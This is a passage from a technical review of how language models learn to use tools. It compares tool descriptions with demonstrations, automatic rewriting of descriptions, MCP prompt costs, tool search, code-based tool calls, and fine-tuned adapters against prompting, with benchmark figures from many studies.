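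Descriptions and demonstrations are also harder to separate than the comparison suggests. The descriptions that Hsieh and colleagues wrote for VisProg include sample calls, and one contrasts correct with incorrect usage, but they don't show several tools working together on a task. Some descriptions also contain advice that a developer would only know to write after seeing the tool fail. For ScienceQA, the researchers noticed that the image captioner was often wrong, so they added a warning to its description and advised the planner to avoid it unless necessary.

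### When demonstrations matter more

Small models can depend much more on demonstrations. *Meta-Tool* (2026) reports these scores for a small model on four kinds of task:

| | API calls | Database queries | Web navigation | Shell commands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Documentation only | 2 | 24 | 26 | 50 | 25.5 |
| Five demonstrations only | 34 | 62 | 28 | 44 | 42.0 |
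| Both | 38 | 64 | 32 | 54 | 47.0 |

Demonstrations helped most with API calls and database queries, where the output has to follow a strict structure. For shell commands, which the model probably knew from its original training, they added little beyond what the documentation provided. Demonstrations therefore help partly by showing the model what form the answer should take. *MCP-Zero* (2025) similarly found that a single example slightly improved a model's requests for tools, and attributes this to the example showing the model how to phrase a request and what each field meant.

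Demonstrations can also show how tools depend on each other. *Learning API Functionality from In-Context Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (2025) proposes working out what undocumented tools do from recorded uses. In one recording, the user wants to reply to an email. The call to `reply_email` needs the email's ID, which comes from an earlier call to `search_emails`. A description of `reply_email` that only listed its arguments would not explain where to get the ID.

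### What a vague or wrong description does

A model's use of an unfamiliar tool depends mainly on the tool's description, so a gap in the description can lead directly to a bad call. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that finds the year a scientific work appeared. For a question about Newton's law of universal gravitation, a model entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title, and the call failed. When the description specified the full title, the model entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, and the call succeeded.

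In *PLAY2PROMPT*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deleted about half of the argument descriptions from part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and left the rest of the text unchanged. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 77.8%, and GPT-4o's from 92.4% to 88.7%.

Many published tools have poor descriptions. Many developers now publish tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to language models that leaves the wording of descriptions almost entirely to the developer. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers, each offering one or more tools. It found 3,449 cases in which the description misstated what an argument means, 3,572 in which it explained the tool's function confusingly, and 3,093 in which it omitted what the tool returns. About 73% of the servers had tool names that other servers also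 used, often generic ones such as `read_file`. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools and found at least one defect in 97.1% of their descriptions. It also found that fuller descriptions raised task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also tested which defects in tool descriptions affect a model's choice of tool. They wrote good and poor versions of the descriptions for ten servers, changing one quality at a time, and replaced the tool names with random identifiers. GPT-4o mini chose a tool for 17.8% of requests when the description made its purpose clear and for 6.2% when it did not. Accurate information raised the figure from 7.1% to 15.9%, while removing clutter raised it only from 9.1% to 10.6%.

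In a second test, GPT-4o mini chose among five real servers that did the same job. When Wang and colleagues improved one server's description, the model picked it 72% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. Since the five were equivalent, the result shows that better wording can get a tool used more often, but not that users got better answers. A provider could presumably attract calls to a worse tool in the same way.

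### Improving descriptions automatically

PLAY2PROMPT, the method that Fang and colleagues developed, improves a description by trying out the tool:

1. A language model calls the tool with various arguments, reads the results and error messages, and tries again until some calls work.
2. For each working call, it writes a question that the call would answer. The question and call together make a demonstration.
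3. Software scores each demonstration and keeps the best. The score is higher if the question fits the call, and also if the model that will use the tool gets the question wrong, because hard examples have more to teach it.
4. The language model rewrites the description in light of that model's errors. Software tests each new version on the demonstrations and keeps the one that leads to the most correct calls.

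In this order, the method starts with a call that works, so it doesn't have to guess the right call for a question. It can also correct a wrong description. One tool's documentation listed two required arguments, `start_date` and `end_date`, but the tool expected `from` and `to`, and both were optional. After several failed attempts, PLAY2PROMPT found the right names.

Fang and colleagues tested the new descriptions and demonstrations separately on the Berkeley leaderboard:

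| Correct calls (%) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 85.9 | 90.8 | 87.0 |
| New descriptions only | 89.9 | 93.6 | 89.0 |
| Original descriptions and new demonstrations | 90.8 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| Both new | 92.9 | 94.5 | 92.5 |

The demonstrations helped more than the new descriptions for two of the three models on this test and for all three on StableToolBench. Hsieh and colleagues found the opposite, but their demonstrations covered only a few of 200 commands. PLAY2PROMPT makes demonstrations for each tool separately and favors cases that the model gets wrong. When half of the argument descriptions were missing, PLAY2PROMPT raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77.8% to 87.3%, recovering all of the accuracy it had lost.

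Like Toolformer's filter, the method suits only tools it can safely call many times. Fang and colleagues add that it fails when a tool needs a long ID or a login token that only another tool can supply.

Guo and colleagues' method, Trace-Free+, trains one language model to rewrite the descriptions of new tools for another model without calling those tools. To create the training data, they ran an agent on 2,189 requests that used 991 tools, and improved the tools' descriptions using general writing guidelines and lessons from the agent's failures. They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model to produce the improved descriptions. Early in training, most examples included a summary of what had happened when the agent used the tool. Later, most contained only the original description and the list of arguments, which is all the model would have for a new tool.

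One tool's original description read only "Get Walk Score", and the entry for its `format` argument had been copied from a movie database. Trace-Free+ added valid ranges for latitude and longitude, the accepted values for `format`, and advice on when not to use the tool.

The next table shows the percentage of requests for which GPT-4.1 completed every step, using tools that the rewriting model had not seen in training. TMDB is a movie database.

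| | Original description | Rewritten from guidelines | Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, single-step sets | 59.2 | 61.6 | 60.7 |
| StableToolBench, multi-step sets | 33.5 | 41.5 | 44.6 |
| TMDB | 49.5 | 58.0 | 74.9 |
| Spotify | 34.9 | 45.7 | 49.3 |

The middle column comes from prompting a model with general guidelines for good descriptions. This simpler method was enough for single-step requests, while the trained model did better on longer tasks, where one wrong argument makes the whole request fail. The gains were much smaller on the Berkeley leaderboard, at most 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

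Trace-Free+ infers limits without checking them against the tool, so it can invent some. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but do not measure how often it happens. An invented limit could be worse than a vague description if it stops the model from making a valid call.

Even simpler rewriting may be enough when developers have records of a model's mistakes. At Microsoft, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, worked on a workplace assistant that chooses among nine tools. They gave a language model the requests that the assistant had wrongly sent to a tool or wrongly failed to send to it, and asked for a new description of the tool. One rewrite produced an average F1 score of 79.2%, the same as repeated rewriting and almost the same as the 79.4% for hand-tuned descriptions. For the one tool that they timed, hand-tuning took two hours and the automatic process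 took under four minutes.

This test was undemanding because Zhou and colleagues replaced one description at a time and left the other eight hand-tuned. Even a description that a language model wrote from the tool's name alone scored 78.4%. The gains were clearer on ToolBench, the collection of about 16,000 APIs from ToolLLM, where the original descriptions were often only a few words long. A single rewrite raised the F1 score by 4.45 points, and up to 30 rounds of rewriting raised it by 5.07.

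Rewriting a description did not help when two tools really overlapped in purpose. The new description worked for the requests used to write it but did much worse on others. Zhou and colleagues treat a large gap in performance between the two sets of requests as a sign that developers should redesign the tools. *AT-AT* (2026) describes a system that can make some of these changes itself. A coding agent searches records of past tasks for repeated failures, then edits the tool's description and, if permitted, the tool's code. By editing the code, it can also change the results and error messages that the model reads after a call.

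## Choosing among hundreds of tools without retraining

Chameleon had 13 tools, few enough to describe in a single prompt. An assistant in 2026 may have hundreds, largely because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Storing all these tools in adapters would keep their descriptions out of the prompt, but it requires training. Developers who want to avoid training have to choose which descriptions to put in the prompt, and when.

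### How the Model Context Protocol fills the prompt

Before MCP, developers wrote separate software for each pairing of an AI application with an outside service. Ten applications and 20 services could need 200 connections. With MCP, each application and each service implements the standard once, which makes 30 implementations. Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024, and developers have since built thousands of MCP servers, according to the company's *Code execution with MCP*. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) cites an estimate of over 10,000. Many servers need private keys or other companies' services. The benchmark uses 70 servers, with 527 tools, selected from 5,588 in an online marketplace.

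The AI application, which MCP calls the host, connects to each server through a component called a client. According to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), the host sends each server the command `tools/list`, and the server returns the name, description and argument schema of every tool it offers. The usual cycle of tool calls then begins, and the host sends each call to the right server with the command `tools/call`.

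The prompt fills up because the host gives the model the details of all the tools along with the user's request. If 200 tools have descriptions of 300 tokens each, they add 60,000 tokens to the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, counted a similar total for a real collection, with 59,278 tokens for 257 tools from 28 servers. Some tools need far longer descriptions. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, an example with only 58 tools takes about 55,000 tokens, including 21,000 for the 11 tools for the messaging service Slack.

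Current models have room for this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* says the model accepts up to a million tokens. But the application sends the descriptions again in every round of the loop. At GPT-5.4's launch price of $2.50 per million input tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 15 cents, so a task with 20 rounds would cost $3 for the descriptions alone. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached, in this case a tenth of the normal price. If every round after the first used the cache, the total would fall to about 44 cents. The cache works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so editing one description there can cancel the discount.

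### Accuracy and the number of tools

A long list of tools can also make the model more likely to choose the wrong one. This is hard to measure because tasks that come with more tools are often harder. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, accuracy was much lower on tasks with many available tools. But it also tended to be lower on those same tasks when the agents had no tools and worked only through the screen.

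Other tests change only the tool list. *HumanMCP* (2026) increased it from 10 tools to 100, and the accuracy of three small models fell by about 10 percentage points each. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy, for example, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports that an earlier study, RAG-MCP, found a clear decline as the number of tools grew from 1 to 11,100.

Irrelevant tools alone do little harm to recent models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, first with only the functions each request needed and then with functions from unrelated fields added to bring the total to 128. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 points, from 83.6% to 81.3%, and four models improved slightly. With only 31 requests, each one changes a model's score by more than 3 points, so only the average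 is informative.

**Similar tools.** Extra tools cause more trouble when they resemble the correct one. *ToolMATH* (2026) varied the number of extra tools and their similarity to the correct ones. Accuracy fell as tasks needed more steps, even with the correct tools available, and it fell faster when the extra tools were very similar. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy. It gives the example of two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, which a retriever or a model can easily confuse.

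A model may also attend less to some parts of a long list than to others. *LongFuncEval* (2025) tests this separately by placing the correct function at five points in a list of random functions, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through. Without this control, researchers could mistake an effect of position for one of length.

Anthropic's current documentation page *Tool search tool* says that Claude chooses less accurately with more than 30 to 50 tools, but it gives no accuracy figures. In the test by Patel and colleagues, the five Claude models lost only about two points on average with 128 functions. The threshold probably depends on how similar the tools are. Anthropic writes that wrong choices are especially common when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

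### Selecting descriptions before the model starts

A retriever can narrow the set of tools before the model begins. Software first converts each tool description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same with the user's request, ranks the tools by their similarity to the request and puts the top few in the prompt.

*Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a retriever on 121 MCP tools. It took less than 91 milliseconds and cut the tokens used for tool descriptions by over 99%. When it supplied a single tool, that tool was correct 92.1% of the time.

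Longer tasks are less forgiving. *MCPVerse* (2025) compared three ways of giving tools to DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a Chinese open model:

| Tools available to the model | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Only those from the correct servers | 56.6 |
| The benchmark's standard set | 52.1 |
| Those from servers chosen by a retriever | 39.8 |

In the last case, the model described the servers it expected to need and software found the five closest matches. A perfect selection would have raised the score by 4.5 points over the standard set, but the real retriever lowered it by 12.3. Gorilla's accuracy had also depended on its retriever. A long list of tools may confuse the model, but it includes the right tool, which a retriever can miss.

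### A search tool for the model

The model can also do the searching itself, during the task. Anthropic describes the process for Claude:

1. The developer submits every tool description but marks most of them as deferred. Anthropic's software can search these, up to 10,000 of them, but keeps them out of the model's context.
2. The model starts with a search tool and, on Anthropic's advice, the three to five tools that it uses most often.
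3. When it needs another tool, it writes a query in ordinary words or a text pattern such as `weather`.
4. Software compares this with the names, descriptions and arguments of the deferred tools and returns up to five matches, unless the model asks for more.
5. The full descriptions of the matches enter the conversation. The model can now call one of them or search again.

The new descriptions come after the existing text, so the beginning of the prompt stays the same and the cache still works.

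In Anthropic's internal tests, published in late 2025, the search tool reduced initial context use from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. On tasks with many MCP tools, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks or say how many there were.

In an internal test, OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks from *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark with 36 real servers and 220 tools. The model either had every tool description in its prompt or had to search for the tools. OpenAI reports that the model used 47% fewer tokens with search and was equally accurate. This saving is smaller than Anthropic's because it covers all the tokens in a task, including tool results.

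The gain in accuracy was 25 points for Opus 4, 8.6 for Opus 4.5 and zero for GPT-5.4. Newer models may be better at choosing from a long list, which would leave cost as the main reason to search. But the two companies used different tests, so this is only a guess.

Every search adds a round trip between the model and the software, so Anthropic considers it faster to load all the tools when there are fewer than about ten. Tools the model has found stay available until software condenses the older part of the conversation, after which the model has to search for them again. According to GitHub's *Tool search*, Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding assistant, uses the method by default with most recent Claude and GPT models when enough tools are connected.

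### Opening groups of tools level by level

Developers can also arrange tools in groups. OpenAI's current *Tool search* documentation describes a group called `crm`, made up of functions for looking up customers and their orders. The model first receives only the group's name and a short description, then gets the details of functions such as `list_open_orders` if it opens the group. For deferred functions outside a group, the model receives each name and description from the start, so deferring them leaves out only the argument schemas.

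Suppose the 200 tools from the earlier example form 20 groups of ten, and each group has a 50-token description. The model first reads 1,000 tokens of group descriptions, then another 3,000 tokens for each group it opens. If it opens two, it reads 7,000 tokens in total instead of 60,000. OpenAI recommends fewer than ten functions per group and says it has trained its models mainly on searching groups and MCP servers.

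OpenAI publishes no separate results for groups, but Zhang tested AnyTool, a system with a similar structure in which language models narrow the search from apps to individual tools. The test used AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps with 456 APIs. For each request, AnyTool typically made 31 calls to the language model before the task began, which took about five minutes and 100,000 tokens. Putting the whole catalog in the prompt would have taken 64,874 tokens, though an agent would have to read them again at every step.

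This kind of search also requires a capable model. Zhang cites results from GatewayBench, a test of software that connects models to MCP servers. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5.4, success fell by an average of 37.6 points for systems that reveal tools level by level and by 11.9 points for those that present them all at once.

Anthropic has suggested a version in which each server is a folder and each tool is a file. The model lists the folders and reads only the files it needs. In Anthropic's example, which is an illustration and not a test, this reduces the tokens from 150,000 to 2,000. Patel and colleagues tested a file-based method alongside their main comparison. When the number of functions rose to 128, all 14 models became less accurate, by 32 points on average. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, fell from 80.6% to 45.2%. The test had the same 31 requests as before, but a drop this large and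 consistent is unlikely to be chance. The files saved space, but the models often failed to find the right one.

### Calling tools through code

Search and grouping reduce the space that descriptions take up, but tool results can take up even more. Anthropic gives the example of finding out which of 20 team members overspent their travel budget. With ordinary calls, the model requests each person's expenses and receives more than 2,000 entries for flights, hotels and meals. It then has to add them up without a calculator. The alternative is for the model to write a program that makes the calls:

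1. The program requests the list of team members, their expenses and the spending limits.
2. At each call, the program pauses while the developer's application runs the tool. The result goes to the program and stays out of the model's context.
3. The program adds up each person's expenses, compares the total with the limit and prints the names of those who exceeded it.
4. The model reads only the printed names.

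In Anthropic's internal tests from 2025, this reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on a test of finding internal information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports further internal results. For a project-management agent with 75 tools, input tokens fell by about 38% and accuracy stayed the same. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations that need only one or two calls per turn, scores didn't change and costs rose by about 8%. A program saves little when the model has to think about each result before making the next call.

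Web research suits the method better, because most of the text on a page is irrelevant to the question. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 wrote code to filter pages before reading them. On two sets of difficult research questions, performance improved by 11% on average with 24% fewer input tokens.

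In an outside comparison, Patel and colleagues tested 14 models on 309 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. Eleven did at least as well with code as with ordinary calls, which are written in a structured format called JSON. GPT-5.6 Sol and its sister model Terra improved most, from 72.2% to 82.8%. But three older OpenAI models did much worse, including GPT-4o, which fell from 81.9% to 55.0%. They wrote the characters `\n` instead of line breaks, so any program longer than one line crashed. Because of these failures, the overall average was slightly lower with code, at 77.0% against 78.6%.

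Code was most useful when a request needed many separate calls. With ordinary calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made up to 70 at once without omitting any. It made every call for only 75% of requests that needed 72, and for none that needed 100. When it wrote a program to make the calls, it made all 100. Programs also used fewer tokens when a request needed more than about 26 calls. Below that, the instructions for writing programs added more tokens than the programs saved.

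This test measures only how well models write calls. The functions returned their own arguments instead of real results, and some programs worked around this. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. Its program called the circumference function but then calculated the value itself. Running a model's code also carries risks, and Anthropic advises developers to isolate the program, limit its resources and monitor it.

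### When one missing tool is enough to fail

Every method that hides descriptions can hide one that the task needs. Suppose a task needs three tools and a retriever finds each of them 90% of the time. If the misses are independent, it finds all three with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73% of the time. For a task with six tools, the figure is 53%. Misses need not be independent. With three tools, the result could be as high as 90% if the retriever always missed them together, or as low as 70% if it never missed more than one at a time.

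Zhang measured how often a retriever finds every tool a request needs, using ToolRet, a collection of 7,961 requests. A standard retriever that returned ten tools found the right one for 67.2% of requests that needed only one. It found the complete set for 42.6% of requests that needed two tools, 16.9% that needed three and 12.9% that needed four or more. The decline was steep partly because each tool was harder to find when a request needed several. For requests that needed two, the retriever found 61.2% of the individual tools. If misses were independent, it would have found both tools for only 37.5% of these requests rather than 42.6%, so misses tended to occur together.

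A search based on the words of a request can miss tools required for the task, because users often don't mention every step. Someone who asks to cancel an order doesn't mention looking up its number, so the search may find the cancellation tool but miss the lookup tool.

The next table shows how often four methods included every required tool in their top 16. AppWorld requests typically need six APIs. MCP-Bench has 103 tasks for the 257 MCP tools mentioned earlier. The language model was DeepSeek-V3.2 throughout.

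| Method | Calls to the language model (AppWorld / MCP-Bench) | AppWorld: complete sets (%) | MCP-Bench: complete sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search by meaning | 0 / 0 | 2.0 | 27.2 |
| Split the request, then search for each part | 1 / 1 | 3.5 | 35.9 |
| AnyTool, searching level by level | 31 / 38 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| COLT, a retriever trained on requests for the same tools | 0 / 0 | 32.8 | 58.3 |

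COLT leaves the language model unchanged, but someone has to label examples to train the retriever (90 for AppWorld). Splitting the request raised the share of individual AppWorld tools found from 19.0% to 41.7% but hardly increased the number of complete tool sets. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) notes that an agent can sometimes finish a task without every tool on the official list, so an incomplete set doesn't always mean failure.

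In AppWorld, an agent nearly always failed when it lacked a tool the task required. Zhang gave the agent the 16 tools COLT selected for each of 60 tasks, with no way to get others. It succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the set was complete and on 2 of the 39 for which it wasn't. It succeeded on 26 of those 39 when given exactly the right tools, so most of the failures came from missing tools rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

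A longer list would recover some of the missing tools. Of those that COLT missed on AppWorld, 58% ranked between 17th and 50th. AppWorld descriptions average about 140 tokens, so extending the list to 50 tools would add roughly 4,800 tokens.

Searching again can help more. In the example with three tools, suppose a second search finds half of what the first missed. The chance of finding each tool then rises from 90% to 95%, and the chance of finding all three from 73% to 86%. If the second search is as good as the first and its misses are independent of the first's, the chances rise to 99% and 97%. But repeating the same query returns the same list, so the model has to identify what is missing and search for it in different words.

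AnyTool often failed to do this despite its many calls to the language model. In 162 of its 241 incomplete AppWorld sets, the main problem was that it had found a tool but not the others that supply that tool's inputs. Zhang ran only its search stage, so AnyTool never tried a call and received no error about a missing order number or password. A model that searches during the task gets such errors and can use them to write its next query. In DTDR, a system described in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, the retriever itself uses the steps so far as well as the original request. Its developers report that it found tools more reliably and that more of the resulting calls succeeded.

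## Prompt or weights: experiments that teach the same tools both ways

A developer who has descriptions of some tools and examples of their use can put this material in the prompt or train a model on it. An experiment to show which works better should use the same base model, tools, examples and test requests for both methods, and count the cost of training and of every later request. Few experiments do all of this. Gorilla compared a fine-tuned LLaMA with GPT models that were only prompted, and Chameleon compared a prompted GPT-4 with much smaller fine-tuned models, so in both papers the models differed as well as the methods.

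Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that unequal conditions also explain why earlier research disagrees about the two methods in general. For their comparison, they created six languages with strict grammars. They gave 18 open models the same sample strings, either as training data or in the prompt, and tested whether each model then assigned higher probability to correct strings than to incorrect ones. Fine-tuning did better when the test strings came from the same language as the samples, but the two methods did equally well when the test strings came from a different language. The results of in-context learning also varied much more from model to model.

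These languages have no meaning and involve no tools, so the results are only a rough guide to tool use. They suggest that fine-tuning helps most when later requests resemble the training examples. Ghosh and colleagues gave both methods the same data but not the same amount of computation, because fine-tuning requires extra computation during training, while in-context learning requires it every time someone uses the model.

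### Eight tasks, with and without training

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, tried to bring three open models up to the level of GPT-4. Their eight tasks included weather requests, home searches, trip booking, editing Google Sheets and moving blocks with a simulated robot arm. (They named this benchmark ToolBench, but it has no connection with ToolLLM's collection of the same name.) The prompt always included API documentation, except in the robot task, and they added three techniques:

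- Training on generated data. A developer wrote templates such as a request for homes in a certain place with a certain number of bedrooms, together with the matching calls. Software filled in the blanks with different values. For home search, 100 templates produced 1,800 training examples.
- Retrieved demonstrations. A retriever picked the three examples most similar to the request from a small handwritten pool, which had 10 examples for home search.
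- A system prompt, meaning fixed instructions at the start of the prompt. These told the model to write only code and not to invent functions.

The table shows the percentage of requests that LLaMA, in its 30-billion-weight version, completed on five of the tasks.

| | Weather | Cat pictures | Home search | Trip booking | Google Sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, documentation only | 39.0 | 49.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
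| LLaMA with demonstrations | 78.0 | 84.0 | 66.0 | 45.0 | 37.1 |
| LLaMA after training | 100 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 4.3 |
| LLaMA with all three techniques | 100 | 94.0 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 with demonstrations and system prompt | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 68.6 |

On the first four tasks, training clearly beat demonstrations, and adding the other techniques to training made little difference. The gain did not come from simple memorization, at least for home search, because no test request needed a combination of functions that appeared in the training data.

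On Google Sheets, the trained model did far worse than the untrained model with three demonstrations. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the reasoning the task requires. To change the price of beef, for example, the model has to work out that the price is in cell C2. But LLaMA could do some of this before training, so training probably made it worse. The task had only 118 training examples, which came directly from the demonstration pool and not from templates. LLaMA's score on the robot task, which had 74 training examples, also fell, from 34.3% with demonstrations alone to 7.5% with all three techniques.

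To measure the contribution of each technique, Xu and colleagues first added them one at a time to the documentation. For each of the three models, the system prompt improved four tasks, the demonstrations improved all eight, and training improved seven. (They didn't test training without demonstrations on the robot task.) They then removed one technique at a time from the full combination and counted the tasks on which the model got worse:

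| Technique removed | LLaMA | StarCoder | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Training | 5 | 5 | 7 |

They conclude that training contributed most. The counts support this, but the counts weigh a drop of one point the same as a drop of fifty and leave out tasks where removing a technique helped. StarCoder, for instance, completed 48.0% of the Google Sheets requests with demonstrations alone and 21.2% with all the techniques combined.

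The experiment also used much more material for training than for prompting. For weather requests, for example, it used 90 templates for training and 18 demonstrations for prompting. It therefore compares two practical methods rather than two ways of using the same examples. A developer took about a day to prepare the templates and demonstrations for one service.

### ParaTool: one adapter for each tool

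Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTool*, come closer to a fair comparison, because they gave the prompt and the training the same tools and drew the examples for both from the same collection. They store each tool in its own adapter. For a matrix of original weights W, an adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices, ABᵀ. Training changes only A and B. The method has three stages:

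1. Each tool's adapter trains separately on examples in which that tool is the correct next call. Every example appears once with the tool's documentation in the prompt and once without it, so the adapter has to learn what the documentation would have supplied.
2. A small neural network called a gate learns to predict the next tool from the request, the calls so far and an encoding of each tool's documentation. It gives every candidate tool a weight, and the weights add up to 1. An extra term in its training discourages it from putting all the weight on one tool.
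3. With the gate fixed, software combines the adapters according to these weights and trains them together, so that they work as a mixture and not only alone.

At each step, the model uses its original weights plus

Δθ = α₁Δθ₁ + α₂Δθ₂ + … + αₙΔθₙ

where Δθᵢ is the adapter for tool i and αᵢ is the weight from the gate.

In one test, a user asked for details of the airport with the code DFW. The gate gave a weight of 0.278 to the tool for airline details and 0.263 to the tool for airport details. The model still called the airport tool, because the mixture included both adapters. When Yu and colleagues loaded only the adapter with the highest weight, the model called the airline tool and received a message that no such airline existed.

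Such recoveries probably depend on the prompt as well as the mixture. ParaTool removes tool descriptions and examples from the prompt, but the template for requests without documentation still lists the names of the available tools and their parameters, so the model can recognize the airport tool by name.

**Accuracy.** Yu and colleagues tested the method on StableToolBench and on part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. StableToolBench is a more repeatable version of ToolLLM's test that replaces the real online services, which can change or disappear, with stored and simulated responses. They used an average of 75 examples per tool for StableToolBench. For the leaderboard, GPT-4o wrote 20 examples per tool, and software combined these into longer ones. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed on StableToolBench and of correct answers on the leaderboard's "live"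 requests, which came from users.

| | StableToolBench: Llama 3.1 8B | StableToolBench: Qwen2.5 7B | Leaderboard, live: Llama 3.1 8B | Leaderboard, live: Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation in the prompt | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Documentation and examples in the prompt | 65.7 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 74.1 |
| One shared adapter for all tools | 35.2 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 45.8 |
| ParaTool | 69.6 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 77.3 |

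ParaTool's headline gains are relative. On StableToolBench, its pass rate was 9.71% higher than with prompting that included documentation and examples, or about 6.4 percentage points higher averaged over the two models. The headline figure for the leaderboard, 4.22%, is close to Qwen's gain on live requests. Both models gained only about 1.2 points on the leaderboard's other requests.

Even the live gains are less solid than they appear, because the average gives equal weight to categories with 1,053, 24 and 16 requests. In the largest category, ParaTool beat the best prompt by 4.1 points with Llama and 1.1 points with Qwen. In each of the two small categories, its lead was about one request.

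Yu and colleagues also found that adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy up to a point and then lowered it. They therefore adjusted the number of examples, up to 40, to get the best results from prompting. This points to an advantage of training, which can use many examples without making the prompt longer. But both models date from 2024, and newer ones may keep improving as more examples are added.

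ParaTool cut the computation needed to answer a request by an average of 92.22% on StableToolBench and by up to 94.45% on the leaderboard. The adapters and the gate accounted for less than 5% of the remaining computation. These savings are relative to prompts that contain both documentation and examples, so the savings over documentation alone must be smaller. The figures also exclude the computation used for training.

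The shared adapter did worse than an untrained model with documentation in its prompt. Yu and colleagues blame the difficulty of separating so many tools in one set of weights. The shared adapter also had far fewer weights than the separate adapters combined. By a rough calculation, an adapter of the size they used adds at least 9 million weights to Llama 3.1, so one for each of the 2,098 tools in StableToolBench adds about 20 billion, more than twice as many as the model itself has.

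Adding a tool to ParaTool takes more than a new description. The developer has to collect examples of the tool's use, train a new adapter and, to follow the full method, repeat the joint training. The model can't use the tool in the meantime. Yu and colleagues suggest training a separate network to produce an adapter from a tool's documentation. They don't test whether their adapters would work even better if the documentation were also in the prompt.

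### Taking a fixed set of tools out of the prompt

Smaller sets of tools may not need separate adapters. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for 23 tools for maintaining industrial equipment. QLoRA saves memory when training adapters by storing the original weights at lower precision.

One request is for the failures of "Chiller 6" that its sensors can detect. The correct plan has four calls, which in order find the machine, list its sensors, list its possible failures, and match failures to sensors. The prompt normally has about 2,400 tokens, of which 2,200 describe the tools. Shemla and colleagues removed the descriptions, which left about 128 tokens, so the trained model had to supply the names of the tools and their arguments from its weights.

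The training data were 1,741 examples that Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write with access to the full descriptions. Shemla and colleagues then tested the models on 30 new requests. The F1 score compared the tools in each plan with those in a reference plan, and another language model rated the plans from 1 to 5.

| | Prompt tokens | F1 | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, untrained, with descriptions | 2,400 | 0.47 | 2.88 |
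| Gemma 4 E4B, untrained, without descriptions | 128 | 0 | 1.88 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, trained, without descriptions | 128 | 0.635 | 3.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, without descriptions | 128 | 0.605 | 3.78 |

A second training run of Gemma with the same settings scored 0.65 and 3.88, so repeated runs can differ by more than the two models do. Both runs still did much better than the untrained model with descriptions.

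The result shows that a small model can plan without tool descriptions after training, but not that the same knowledge is better placed in the weights than in the prompt. The trained model was trained on many complete plans, while the untrained one received descriptions but no demonstrations. Shemla and colleagues also didn't test the trained model with the descriptions in its prompt, which would separate the benefit of training from the benefit of a shorter prompt.

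Another comparison in the same paper suggests that practice matters a great deal. Gemma scored 3.90 after training only on about 1,200 examples of requests and plans, but 2.59 after training only on about 500 facts about the tools, such as which arguments each one takes. The second score was lower than that of the untrained model given descriptions of the tools. This is weak evidence because the two datasets differ in size.

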